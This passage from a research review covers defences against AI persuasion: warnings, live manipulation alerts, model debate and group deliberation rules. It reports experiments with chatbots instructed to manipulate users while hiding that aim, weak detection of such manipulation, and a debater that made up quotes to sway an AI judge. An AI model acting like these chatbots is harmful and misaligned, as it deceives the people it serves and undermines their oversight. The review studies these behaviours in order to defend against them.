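Across both experiments, the warnings cut attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). This was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, so the percentage alone can make the protection sound larger than it was. However, the percentage may understate the share of persuasion that the warnings prevented. People who give an extreme first answer often give a milder one the second time, whatever they hear in between. Since the models argued against those first answers, some of the change without a warning may have been this ordinary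 shift, which a warning would not stop.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, and the warning that named the model's side reduced it by 3.5. People can probably tell which side a chatbot is on from its first message or two, so naming it in advance adds little. But the experiment was too small to rule out a further benefit of two or three points.

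*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compares the two kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot from "a campaign promoting this policy". Some participants saw the European Union's new label for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner throughout it. Others saw the same label with an added notice that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide that goal. The notice also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted part of its instructions.

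| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No label or notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, with the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. The fuller notice halved the shift, but it combined the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal, so we can't tell which part people responded to. The researchers chose 60 issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive, so the effect in points may be smaller on other issues.

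Disclosing an aim does not always work this well. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect. This may be because the sponsored books were as good as the others on average, so the buyers had little to lose. Someone who learns that a campaign is trying to change their politics may feel they have more at stake.

### Why the aim matters more than the source

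The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a theory in 1994 that would explain these results. According to their persuasion knowledge model, people learn over their lives how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them. When people recognise such an attempt, they use this knowledge and read the message differently. For example, someone who admired a car review may wonder what it left out once they learn that the dealer wrote it.

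On this theory, a disclosure helps only if people learn something new from it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The label therefore added almost nothing to what participants knew, while the notice about the chatbot's instructions gave them a reason to examine its arguments.

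People who saw the fuller notice said they looked for flaws and argued back in their heads more than people who saw only the label did. They also rated the chatbot about five points colder and the conversation as more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen nothing, which suggests they did not simply stop listening. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, because the researchers measured the reactions after attitudes had changed.

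The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, which prepare the body by exposing it to a weakened germ. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) explains that inoculation has two parts. People first recognise that someone could attack their view, and then practise answering a weak version of the attack. A warning about a chatbot's aim supplies only the first part. A teacher could supply both by showing students a one-sided chatbot answer and having them work out what it omitted.

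Researchers have tried this approach, also called prebunking, against misinformation online. In one field experiment, 90-second videos on YouTube made viewers better at recognising manipulation techniques such as scapegoating. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but made them better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. However, a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything.

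Komissarov argues that students learn how much to trust AI by being caught out by its mistakes, and that telling them about those mistakes is not enough. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is informal observations from Komissarov's own courses.

### Alerts during the conversation

Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM to point out manipulative sentences during a conversation, which a warning at the start can't do. People used it while talking to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing their money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it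 might serve.

Belief moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim among the 250 people without the interface, and 3.3 points among the 238 people who had it. The interface reduced the shift by 78%, more than any of the written warnings did.

However, DISARM's interface took its alerts from the chatbot's own plan, so it did not have to detect anything. Before writing each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and which hidden aim to use, if any. A tool monitoring another company's chatbot would have to infer any tactic or hidden aim from the text alone.

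Smith and colleagues tried to build such a detector and gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately. A language model's labels matched theirs little more often than chance would predict, with kappa scores between 0.01 and 0.11 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 78% figure therefore estimates what alerts might achieve with inside information. Better software may not solve this problem, since even careful human readers disagreed about which replies were manipulative.

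The experiment also tested the whole interface at once, so much of the effect may have come from the first notice, given how well a single paragraph worked for Orchinik and Rand. Even with the alerts on screen, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and about 40% of their messages showed no resistance at all. Their trust in the chatbot also fell more than their willingness to act on its advice.

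AI Watchdog is a more realistic test because its detector had only the text of the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers scripted 10 of the chatbot's 28 replies to include a manipulative technique, such as flattery, favouring one brand or claiming to have human memories. The detector, a separate model, checked each exchange. In two of the five groups, when it flagged possible manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and the user saw a short prompt to reconsider.

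| Protection | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative techniques beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, and writing an example of one | 59.3% |
| Live alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alert differed reliably from no protection. It helped most clearly when the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the unprotected group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable alerts. The researchers had expected the written reply to make alerts work better by forcing people to stop and think, but they found no sign of this. With 30 people in each group, the study is too small to rank the four protections.

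The alerts did not seem to make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the messages scripted as manipulative, and the alerts did not reliably change this. People may have paused at the right moment without accepting that the chatbot was manipulating them. Or they may have become warier of all its suggestions, good and bad. The percentages in the table don't show which happened, because they cover only the suggestions that the researchers scripted as manipulative.

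### Warnings against accurate chatbots

A warning that makes people ignore everything a chatbot tells them would also lead them to dismiss true information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, showed how this can happen. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed not to fabricate evidence, tried to persuade them of the economists' view.

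Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no notice. It fell by 0.86 points among people who first read a notice that ChatGPT's training data and the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured the other party. The notice reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and lowered the share who abandoned the misconception altogether from 34% to 22%. People who read it wrote more and argued more, so it seems to have worked by provoking resistance, much as the warnings against misleading chatbots did.

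The details about Altman were all true. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, while Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers could therefore give the two groups opposite impressions of the same chatbot by choosing which facts to show them. A politician could use the same method to stop supporters from listening to an accurate chatbot.

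A milder notice, which mentioned only a partisan slant in the training data, cut persuasion by 23%. But people who read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts changed their minds about as much as people who read no notice. This seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's finding that a general warning worked. The results may differ because Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned attempts to persuade and manipulate, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice described an unintended flaw.

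Accurate arguments can sometimes still persuade people who have been warned. *Just the facts* found that telling people the model would try to change their minds did not significantly weaken its debunking, though the experiment could have missed a modest reduction. Perhaps people can accept good evidence from a persuader whose aim they know, but doubt the evidence if they think the persuader is hostile.

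### Discernment and the cost of a warning

Discernment means being persuaded more by accurate content than by misleading content. People who ignore all chatbots lack it, as do people who believe them all. A good warning would reduce the effect of misleading conversations without reducing the effect of accurate ones.

Suppose that 90% of conversations are accurate and the other 10% are misleading. Each accurate conversation moves belief 12 points towards the truth, and each misleading one moves it 12 points away. These shifts are similar to those that GPT-4o produced when it argued against conspiracy theories and for them. If *p* is the share of accurate conversations, and accurate and misleading conversations move belief by *a* and *m* points, the average gain towards the truth is

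*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *m* = 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12 = 9.6 points.

| Warning | Accurate conversation | Misleading conversation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +12 | −12 | 9.6 |
| Halves every shift | +6 | −6 | 4.8 |
| Halves only misleading shifts | +12 | −6 | 10.2 |

A warning that halves every shift halves the influence of misleading conversations, but it also halves the average gain, to 4.8 points. It doesn't improve discernment, because accurate and misleading conversations still move people equally far. A warning that halved only the misleading shifts would raise the average gain by just 0.6 points, since misleading conversations are rare in this example. If it also reduced each accurate shift by more than about 0.7 points, people would end up further from the truth on average than with no warning.

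The answer changes when misleading conversations are common. If they made up 80% of the total, people would move an average of 7.2 points away from the truth, and a warning that halved every shift would reduce this to 3.6. This is a reason to put warnings where misleading content is most likely, such as on a political campaign's chatbot, rather than on every conversation. The severity of the harm also matters, because a false belief about a medicine may do far more harm than a true belief about the Moon landings does good. In the original example, the same warning would be worthwhile if each point of misleading influence did more than nine times as much harm as a point of accurate influence did good.

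The experiments don't yet show where real warnings fall between these cases. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but people can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss an accurate argument. They tested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and acknowledge that their warning might work differently on factual beliefs. DISARM's users all faced a manipulative chatbot, so that experiment can't show whether its notices would turn people against an honest one. A direct test would show people the same warning before accurate and misleading conversations about the same claims.

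### Getting used to alerts

All of these experiments measured protection within a single session. People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. Researchers have documented this effect, called habituation, with computer security messages. Changing how a warning looks slows the decline. People are also more likely to disregard a message that interrupts a task.

Smith and colleagues took account of this when they designed DISARM. They interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version, and some found its repeated warnings burdensome and its detailed side panel overwhelming. The final version therefore interrupts people once and lets them choose whether to open the remaining explanations. This is less annoying, but people may open fewer explanations as the novelty wears off.

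False alarms could make habituation worse. In the AI Watchdog group with dismissable alerts, the detector caught about 87% of the scripted manipulation but also flagged about 23% of the other replies. Roughly one alert in three was false, in a test where more than a third of the replies were manipulative by design.

Ordinary conversations probably contain much less manipulation. When Akbulut and colleagues simulated conversations in which a model was helping a user decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic. In 1,000 such replies, a detector with AI Watchdog's error rates would catch about 17 of the 19 manipulative ones and raise about 222 false alarms, so only 7% of its alerts would be right. A higher alert threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more manipulation.

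## Does hearing two opposing models help people judge claims?

A warning can make people careful without telling them which of a model's claims are wrong. A second model arguing the other side could point those out. In two recent experiments, people's accuracy in judging factual claims rose after a debate between models, by 7 percentage points in one and 16 in the other. A single model arguing an assigned side brought no improvement. Several earlier experiments found no benefit from debate, and there is little evidence on whether it helps with questions of political values.

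### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either model chooses between the answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that neither debater can get away with a claim that its opponent can convincingly refute, so honesty should win as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

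Debate could help when a model misleads people with a selection of true facts. Suppose a model argues that a new vaccine caused a rise in heart attacks. It gives true figures for the rise but leaves out that the rise began a year before the vaccine was introduced. Someone who hears only this model has to know that already or think to ask when the rise began. In a debate, the opposing model can mention it.

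Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used this procedure:

1. The judge reads a claim, answers true or false, and rates their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. One model argues that the claim is true, and another argues that it is false.
3. The judge can question either model or ask for clarification.
4. The models and the judge repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have completed three rounds.
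5. The judge answers again, with a new confidence rating and written reasons.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues an assigned side and answers the judge's questions. The assigned side is right half the time, so a judge can't do well by always trusting the model or always doubting it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. But an ordinary chatbot isn't told to defend the wrong answer half the time, so consultancy is a harsher test than ordinary chatbot use.

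### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, including one that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. GPT-4o played every debater and consultant, and had relevant sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

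| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the latter was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

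Both groups gained about 7 points from debate and differed only in how consultancy affected them, so these figures don't show that debate suits people with mainstream views better. A direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior beliefs was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

The small average change after consultancy conceals large movements in both directions.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's side | Judges who were right afterwards |
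|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

When a consultant argued for the wrong answer against judges who had been right, only about half of the judges stayed right (39.5% of mainstream judges and 60.9% of sceptics). The sceptics don't seem to have been more stubborn in general, because a consultant who was right won over 72.1% of the sceptics who had been wrong, close to the 77.5% of mainstream judges who had been wrong. Each percentage comes from only 40 to 76 sessions.

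Debate protected mainstream judges better than consultancy did. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics changed their answers in similar ways in both formats.

A reliable adviser might still be better than a debate. Taking all the sessions in the second table together, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If an adviser were right a share *q* of the time and judges reacted to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

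84 × *q* + 37 × (1 − *q*) percent,

which reaches the 70% achieved with debate when *q* is about 0.7. On this rough estimate, people would do better with a single adviser that is right more than 70% of the time. Debate is most valuable when people have good reason to doubt the adviser, or when someone may have set it up to mislead them.

### Knowing how sure to be

Debate also improved calibration, or how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% confident scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong.

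Judges' confidence ratings scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so the ratings after consultancy were worse than that. The scale may partly explain the poor scores, because a person who gives a confidence of 20 out of 100 probably means that they are guessing, not that they are 80% sure of being wrong. But people were overconfident after both kinds of session, especially when they rated their confidence above 80.

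### Earlier experiments with hidden stories

Most of the earlier experiments asked difficult questions about short stories, and the first results were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), reading one argument for each of two answers did not make people more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same researchers, added a round of counter-arguments. Judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who saw only excerpts, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone could also look through the story for a few minutes, so they needed the debaters less.

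Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judges. The debaters, most of them students from a university debate team, could reveal short quotes that the software confirmed were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, which was not a reliable difference. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotes and unconvincing when it argued for a wrong answer, so it was less likely than a skilled human consultant to mislead the judges.

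A few months later, debate between better AI models showed a clear benefit. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo draft 16 versions of each argument and use the one that seemed most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help. When judges could not ask the debaters questions, the judgements they made with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. Letting judges ask questions did not make them more accurate, perhaps because the debaters already covered what mattered.

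Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were and tested the effect on AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The result for consultants resembles the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy in the UK study of 707 political issues, where the models also had no opponent. When models face an opponent and their quotes can be verified, persuasive skill seems to help the side that is right more than the side that is wrong.

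That advantage may depend on the debaters having information that the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also used AI judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every task. Judges did better with debate than alone when only the debaters could see the source text, but results on other tasks were mixed.

### A newer test without a hidden text

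In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Each debater wrote three messages of up to 100 words.

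Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate about the question they were judging (p = 0.028). Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a consultant, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The gain is more than twice as large as in the COVID-19 study, but these judges started below the 50% that guessing would produce. If the debates had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by nearly 9 points. The final gap between debate and consultancy was about 9 points, but the published percentages imply roughly 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to rule out chance for a gap of that size. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrected people's errors than that it worked better than consultancy.

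Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the interval includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

Confidence predicted accuracy less well than in Khan and colleagues' study. Among people who had read a debate about the question, 74% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 were right, compared with 61% of all judgements.

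Having another model judge the debate might save people time. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but did not reliably help most of the other models they tested. The accuracy of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Matched opponents, shared sources and an able judge

The basic argument for debate depends on the honest side being able to expose the other side's errors, which it often can't do. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the cases where the judge chose the wrong one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and reports results consistent with this.

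Researchers usually have two copies of the same model debate so that the sides are equally skilled, but both copies may share a false belief that neither challenges. Identical debaters can still have unequal chances if one speaks last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found a significant bias towards the second speaker. Carro and colleagues avoided this bias by having both debaters write at the same time.

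Shared sources matter because a debater could otherwise invent its evidence. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified quotes, because without them a judge who can't see the story can't tell a false version from the real one. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no tool for verifying quotes and people's judgements still improved, so verified quotes may not be essential. But companies train these models to be truthful, and someone trying to mislead the public could use a less truthful one.

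The judge also has to notice which rebuttal succeeded. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a debater that was supposed to criticise its opponent's mathematics instead routinely made up quotes or falsely claimed that the opponent had misread the question. This easily swayed the AI judge. Giving the opponent another turn seemed to help, but the evidence is tentative.

Human judges make simpler mistakes. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the human debates they got wrong. In 25%, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Requiring at least two rounds would prevent the second mistake.

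### Too many claims to answer

Word limits kept these debates manageable. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words for a whole debate, and Carro and colleagues allowed 600. Political campaigns have no reason to accept such limits, because models that make more claims tend to be more persuasive.

The most persuasive system in the UK study would make an estimated 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, nearly seven of them inaccurate. An opponent that spent all of its 300 words on rebuttal would have about 43 for each inaccurate claim. A statistic made up in one sentence can take several to refute. If some claims go unanswered, a judge might assume they are true, or give up on the details and return to their first opinion.

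Strict and equal limits on the number of claims might prevent this, but none of these experiments tested what happens without limits. Longer debates could give the honest side time to catch up, but the judge would need more patience.

### Asking one chatbot for both sides

Anyone can ask a chatbot for the best case on each side of a claim without setting up a formal debate. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested something similar with 80 people, who each checked 20 claims. When ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with an explanation, people were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had no help with the same claims. Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to follow a wrong explanation.

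But overall, people who saw both sides were no more accurate than people who read relevant Wikipedia passages. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with about one minute for a one-sided explanation, but it doesn't depend on how fairly a model presents the arguments.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had people judge whether AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw arguments for and against each answer judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. People who saw arguments on both sides rejected about 53% of the wrong answers, while those who saw only arguments in favour rejected about 42% (both percentages are inferred from the published figures). Each group had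 only 25 people, so these differences are uncertain.

Some of debate's benefit may come from seeing both cases, even if neither side responds to the other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions an earlier project that compared debate with several simpler methods, the strongest of which gave the judge a separate one-sided case for each answer.

But when one chatbot writes both cases, their fairness depends on its instructions. A model with a hidden aim could argue strongly for its own side and weakly for the other, and the reader might think they had heard a fair debate. Asking a different company's model to criticise the first model's answer would be safer, though these studies did not test that.

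### Value questions and rival campaigns

Debate can't be scored for accuracy on a question of values. Suppose two models argue about a fuel tax. One can correct the other's figures on what the tax would cost a typical family, but it can't refute someone's view that cheap travel matters more than lower emissions. A debate may still help people see which part of a disagreement is factual.

Even two copies of the same model may not be equally persuasive on such questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measured which side models preferred on subjective questions before they debated, and found that they were more persuasive when arguing for that side. If a model leans towards one side of the fuel tax question, a debate between two copies could favour that side even if neither copy says anything false.

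*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots with different attitudes in an experiment with 83 people. Of those who talked to a balanced chatbot, 31% changed their opinion, versus 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them. This suggests that a balanced chatbot influences people less than one that always opposes them. It doesn't show that people who talked to the balanced chatbot judged the issue better, since some of those who changed their minds may have had good reasons to.

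Political scientists recognised the importance of competing messages before chatbots existed. In a 2007 study, Dennis Chong and James Druckman argued that earlier experiments had exaggerated the power of framing, which means presenting an issue in a way that emphasises one aspect of it. Most of those experiments had shown people a single frame with no competing message, according to adambrown.info's *Chong and Druckman framing public opinion in competitive democracies*. Chong and Druckman therefore used a strong and a weak frame on each side of an issue.

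The same criticism applies to most experiments on AI persuasion, because nobody in them argued the other side. If people also talked to an equally persuasive model arguing the opposite, the two effects might largely cancel out.

The effects of two opposing persuaders would not cancel out if only one side had a capable model. Hackenburg and colleagues note that decisions about laws, investments and institutions usually involve rival parties trying to persuade the same people. In their experiments, models moved opinions by about 13 points and elite human debaters by 8.3. If these effects added up, someone who heard both would end up nearly 5 points closer to the model's side, whether or not that side was right. But each participant talked to only one persuader. A human expert who could see the model's arguments might do better by exposing its false claims, provided the audience stayed to listen.

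## Which ways of running a group discussion protect its decision?

Two opposing models can help a person judge a claim, but committees, juries and boards have to reach one decision together. How they run their discussion affects whether anyone catches a shared mistake. Private votes, separate small groups and balanced briefings each have some evidence in their favour. AI facilitators, which steer how a group discusses without supplying the answer, improved decisions in one large experiment but not in another. We know of no experiment that tests how human groups using different discussion rules respond to a misleading model. We can therefore only infer from studies of other group mistakes how well these methods would protect a group from such a model.

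### Private judgements before and after

A group can ask every member to write down an answer privately before the discussion and again after it. The first answers record what people thought before anyone in the room influenced them, and the second let doubters disagree without facing the majority. If seven members of a nine-person hiring panel favour one candidate beforehand and only two do afterwards, the chair can ask what changed their minds and check whether it is true before the panel makes an offer.

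Agreement alone is a poor guide to accuracy. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) analysed 100 online groups whose members worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, first alone and then together. Discussion helped overall, raising average accuracy in 41% of the groups and lowering it in only 4%. But more groups agreed unanimously on a wrong answer (13%) than on the right one (11%).

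Silence can also be mistaken for agreement. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. In 24% of the groups, everyone's last recorded answer was the same, but a chair who counted only the people who had posted would have seen unanimity in 57%.

Members' first private answers protect a group only if they are given before anyone consults a model, because otherwise they may already contain the model's error. Recording the answers also corrects errors only if somebody acts on what is found in them.

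### Small groups, then an average

When a question has a numerical answer, such as a cost or a forecast, a large group can split into small ones. Members first make their own estimates, then each small group tries to agree on a figure, and the organisers average the groups' figures. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) summarises research in which people answered questions such as how many countries there are in the Southern Hemisphere. Averaging the small groups' answers was more accurate than averaging the independent estimates of a large crowd, and several later studies found the same. Members of a group can talk one another out of implausible estimates, and keeping the groups apart stops one group's mistake from spreading to the rest.

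Suppose ten groups estimate the cost of repairing a bridge, and the true cost is £2 million. Nine groups settle on that figure, but a misleading model persuades the tenth that it will cost £5 million. The average is (9 × 2 + 5) ÷ 10 = £2.3 million, and the median, or middle answer, is still £2 million. In a single large meeting, the model could have addressed everyone. But if all ten groups consult the model and believe it, both the average and the median become £5 million.

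Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' own experiments tested language models instead of people. Groups of three different models estimated the number of small disks in a jar more accurately after discussing it, but groups of three copies of the same model did not improve. The result may not apply to people, but it fits the idea that discussion helps only when members start with different errors. An organisation that lets its groups use AI could therefore give each group models from different companies.

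Studies of how people influence one another's estimates have had mixed results, and some found that this influence made crowds less accurate because people went along with the group. Averaging estimates also doesn't suit every decision, such as a choice between three job candidates.

### Facts that only one member knows

Members of a group often hold different pieces of the evidence. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile, a task whose right answer appears only if members share facts that each holds alone. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, on measures such as publications, teaching and funding, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and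 each member also saw two that the others did not. The table counts the exceptional ratings.

| Information | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All that member 1 sees | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All that member 2 sees | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| All that member 3 sees | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten ratings together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, and only by pooling their information can they see that A is the best.

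Groups often fail at such tasks because they spend much of the discussion on facts that everyone already has. People also discount facts that count against their first choice, and they find a fact more convincing when a second person can confirm it. As a result, groups most easily ignore the facts that only one member has, which are the most useful ones in these tasks.

A general reminder to share information may not be enough. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) showed some groups a message before their discussion saying that people might have different information and should share it. These groups mentioned 1.3 more facts on average than groups without the message, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding an untrained human facilitator made no clear difference either.

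Every fact in these tasks is true, so sharing information is safer than in many real meetings. If a chatbot has misled one member, the information that only that member has may be false. Someone then has to ask where each new claim came from, as well as encourage people to speak up.

### Two experiments with AI facilitators

Both teams also tested a language model as a facilitator, without telling it which option was right. Córdova and colleagues found that 56.5% of groups with the facilitator reached the right decision (52 of 92), compared with 32.6% of groups without one (15 of 46). In Alsobay and colleagues' study, groups with the model mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts, and all five members contributed something new in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of unaided groups. But the model did not improve decisions. Only 23% of groups with it chose the right option, compared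 with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 138 groups of three | 281 groups of five |
| Decision | Which professor to hire | Which city should host a sporting event |
| Members' first favourites | All different | All the same wrong city |
| How to find the best option | Count the exceptional ratings | Weigh good points against bad ones |
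| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| When the model spoke | When it judged that a message would help | Every 90 seconds, and when someone addressed it |
| What the model did | Summarised, prompted quiet members and argued for a rival option | Asked everyone to share and kept track of pros and cons |
| Success | All members chose the right option | Most members reported the right option |

The difference in tasks may explain most of the disagreement. Alsobay and colleagues scored each city by subtracting its bad points from its good ones, which gave the best city 6 and the others 2 and 0. But they handed out the facts so that the second-best city looked best to every member. In 60% of the unaided groups, members mentioned enough facts for the best city to come out ahead on this score, yet only 31% of the groups chose it. Their main problem was how they weighed the facts they had, and the extra facts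 shared with the model's help raised the 60% only to 63%. Weighing the facts was easier in the professor task, because anyone who had heard all the ratings could count them.

The facilitators also worked differently. GPT-5 is a newer model than GPT-4o. After each message, it scored three possible replies from 0 to 100 for helpfulness and sent the best one only if it scored above 70. When a group agreed quickly, it could argue for another candidate, which the GPT-4o facilitator did not do. The version that addressed the whole group also had information on which member held which kind of rating, though not the ratings themselves, so it could direct questions to the right person. A facilitator in a real meeting would rarely know this. Because Córdova and colleagues tested all these features together, we can't tell which ones helped.

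Their measure of success may also have favoured groups with a facilitator. A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the gain may therefore have come from helping groups agree rather than from helping them find the right answer.

If every member has consulted the same misleading model, the group will resemble the ones choosing a city, because everyone will start with the same wrong favourite. The city experiment, which had the less encouraging result, is therefore closer to the threat. Córdova and colleagues note that their task would have been harder if members had shared a wrong first preference.

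### Assigned dissent

A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group is settling on, to bring out objections that nobody has raised. People who do this risk annoying their colleagues, and their arguments can seem insincere because everyone knows they are playing a part. A language model could take the role instead, so that no member has to risk annoying the others.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested this with 48 people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. The instructions gave the junior reasons to prefer a different option from the one the seniors preferred. The groups decided whom to promote and which company to work with. In one of their two discussions, GPT-4o raised a counterargument about every eight messages.

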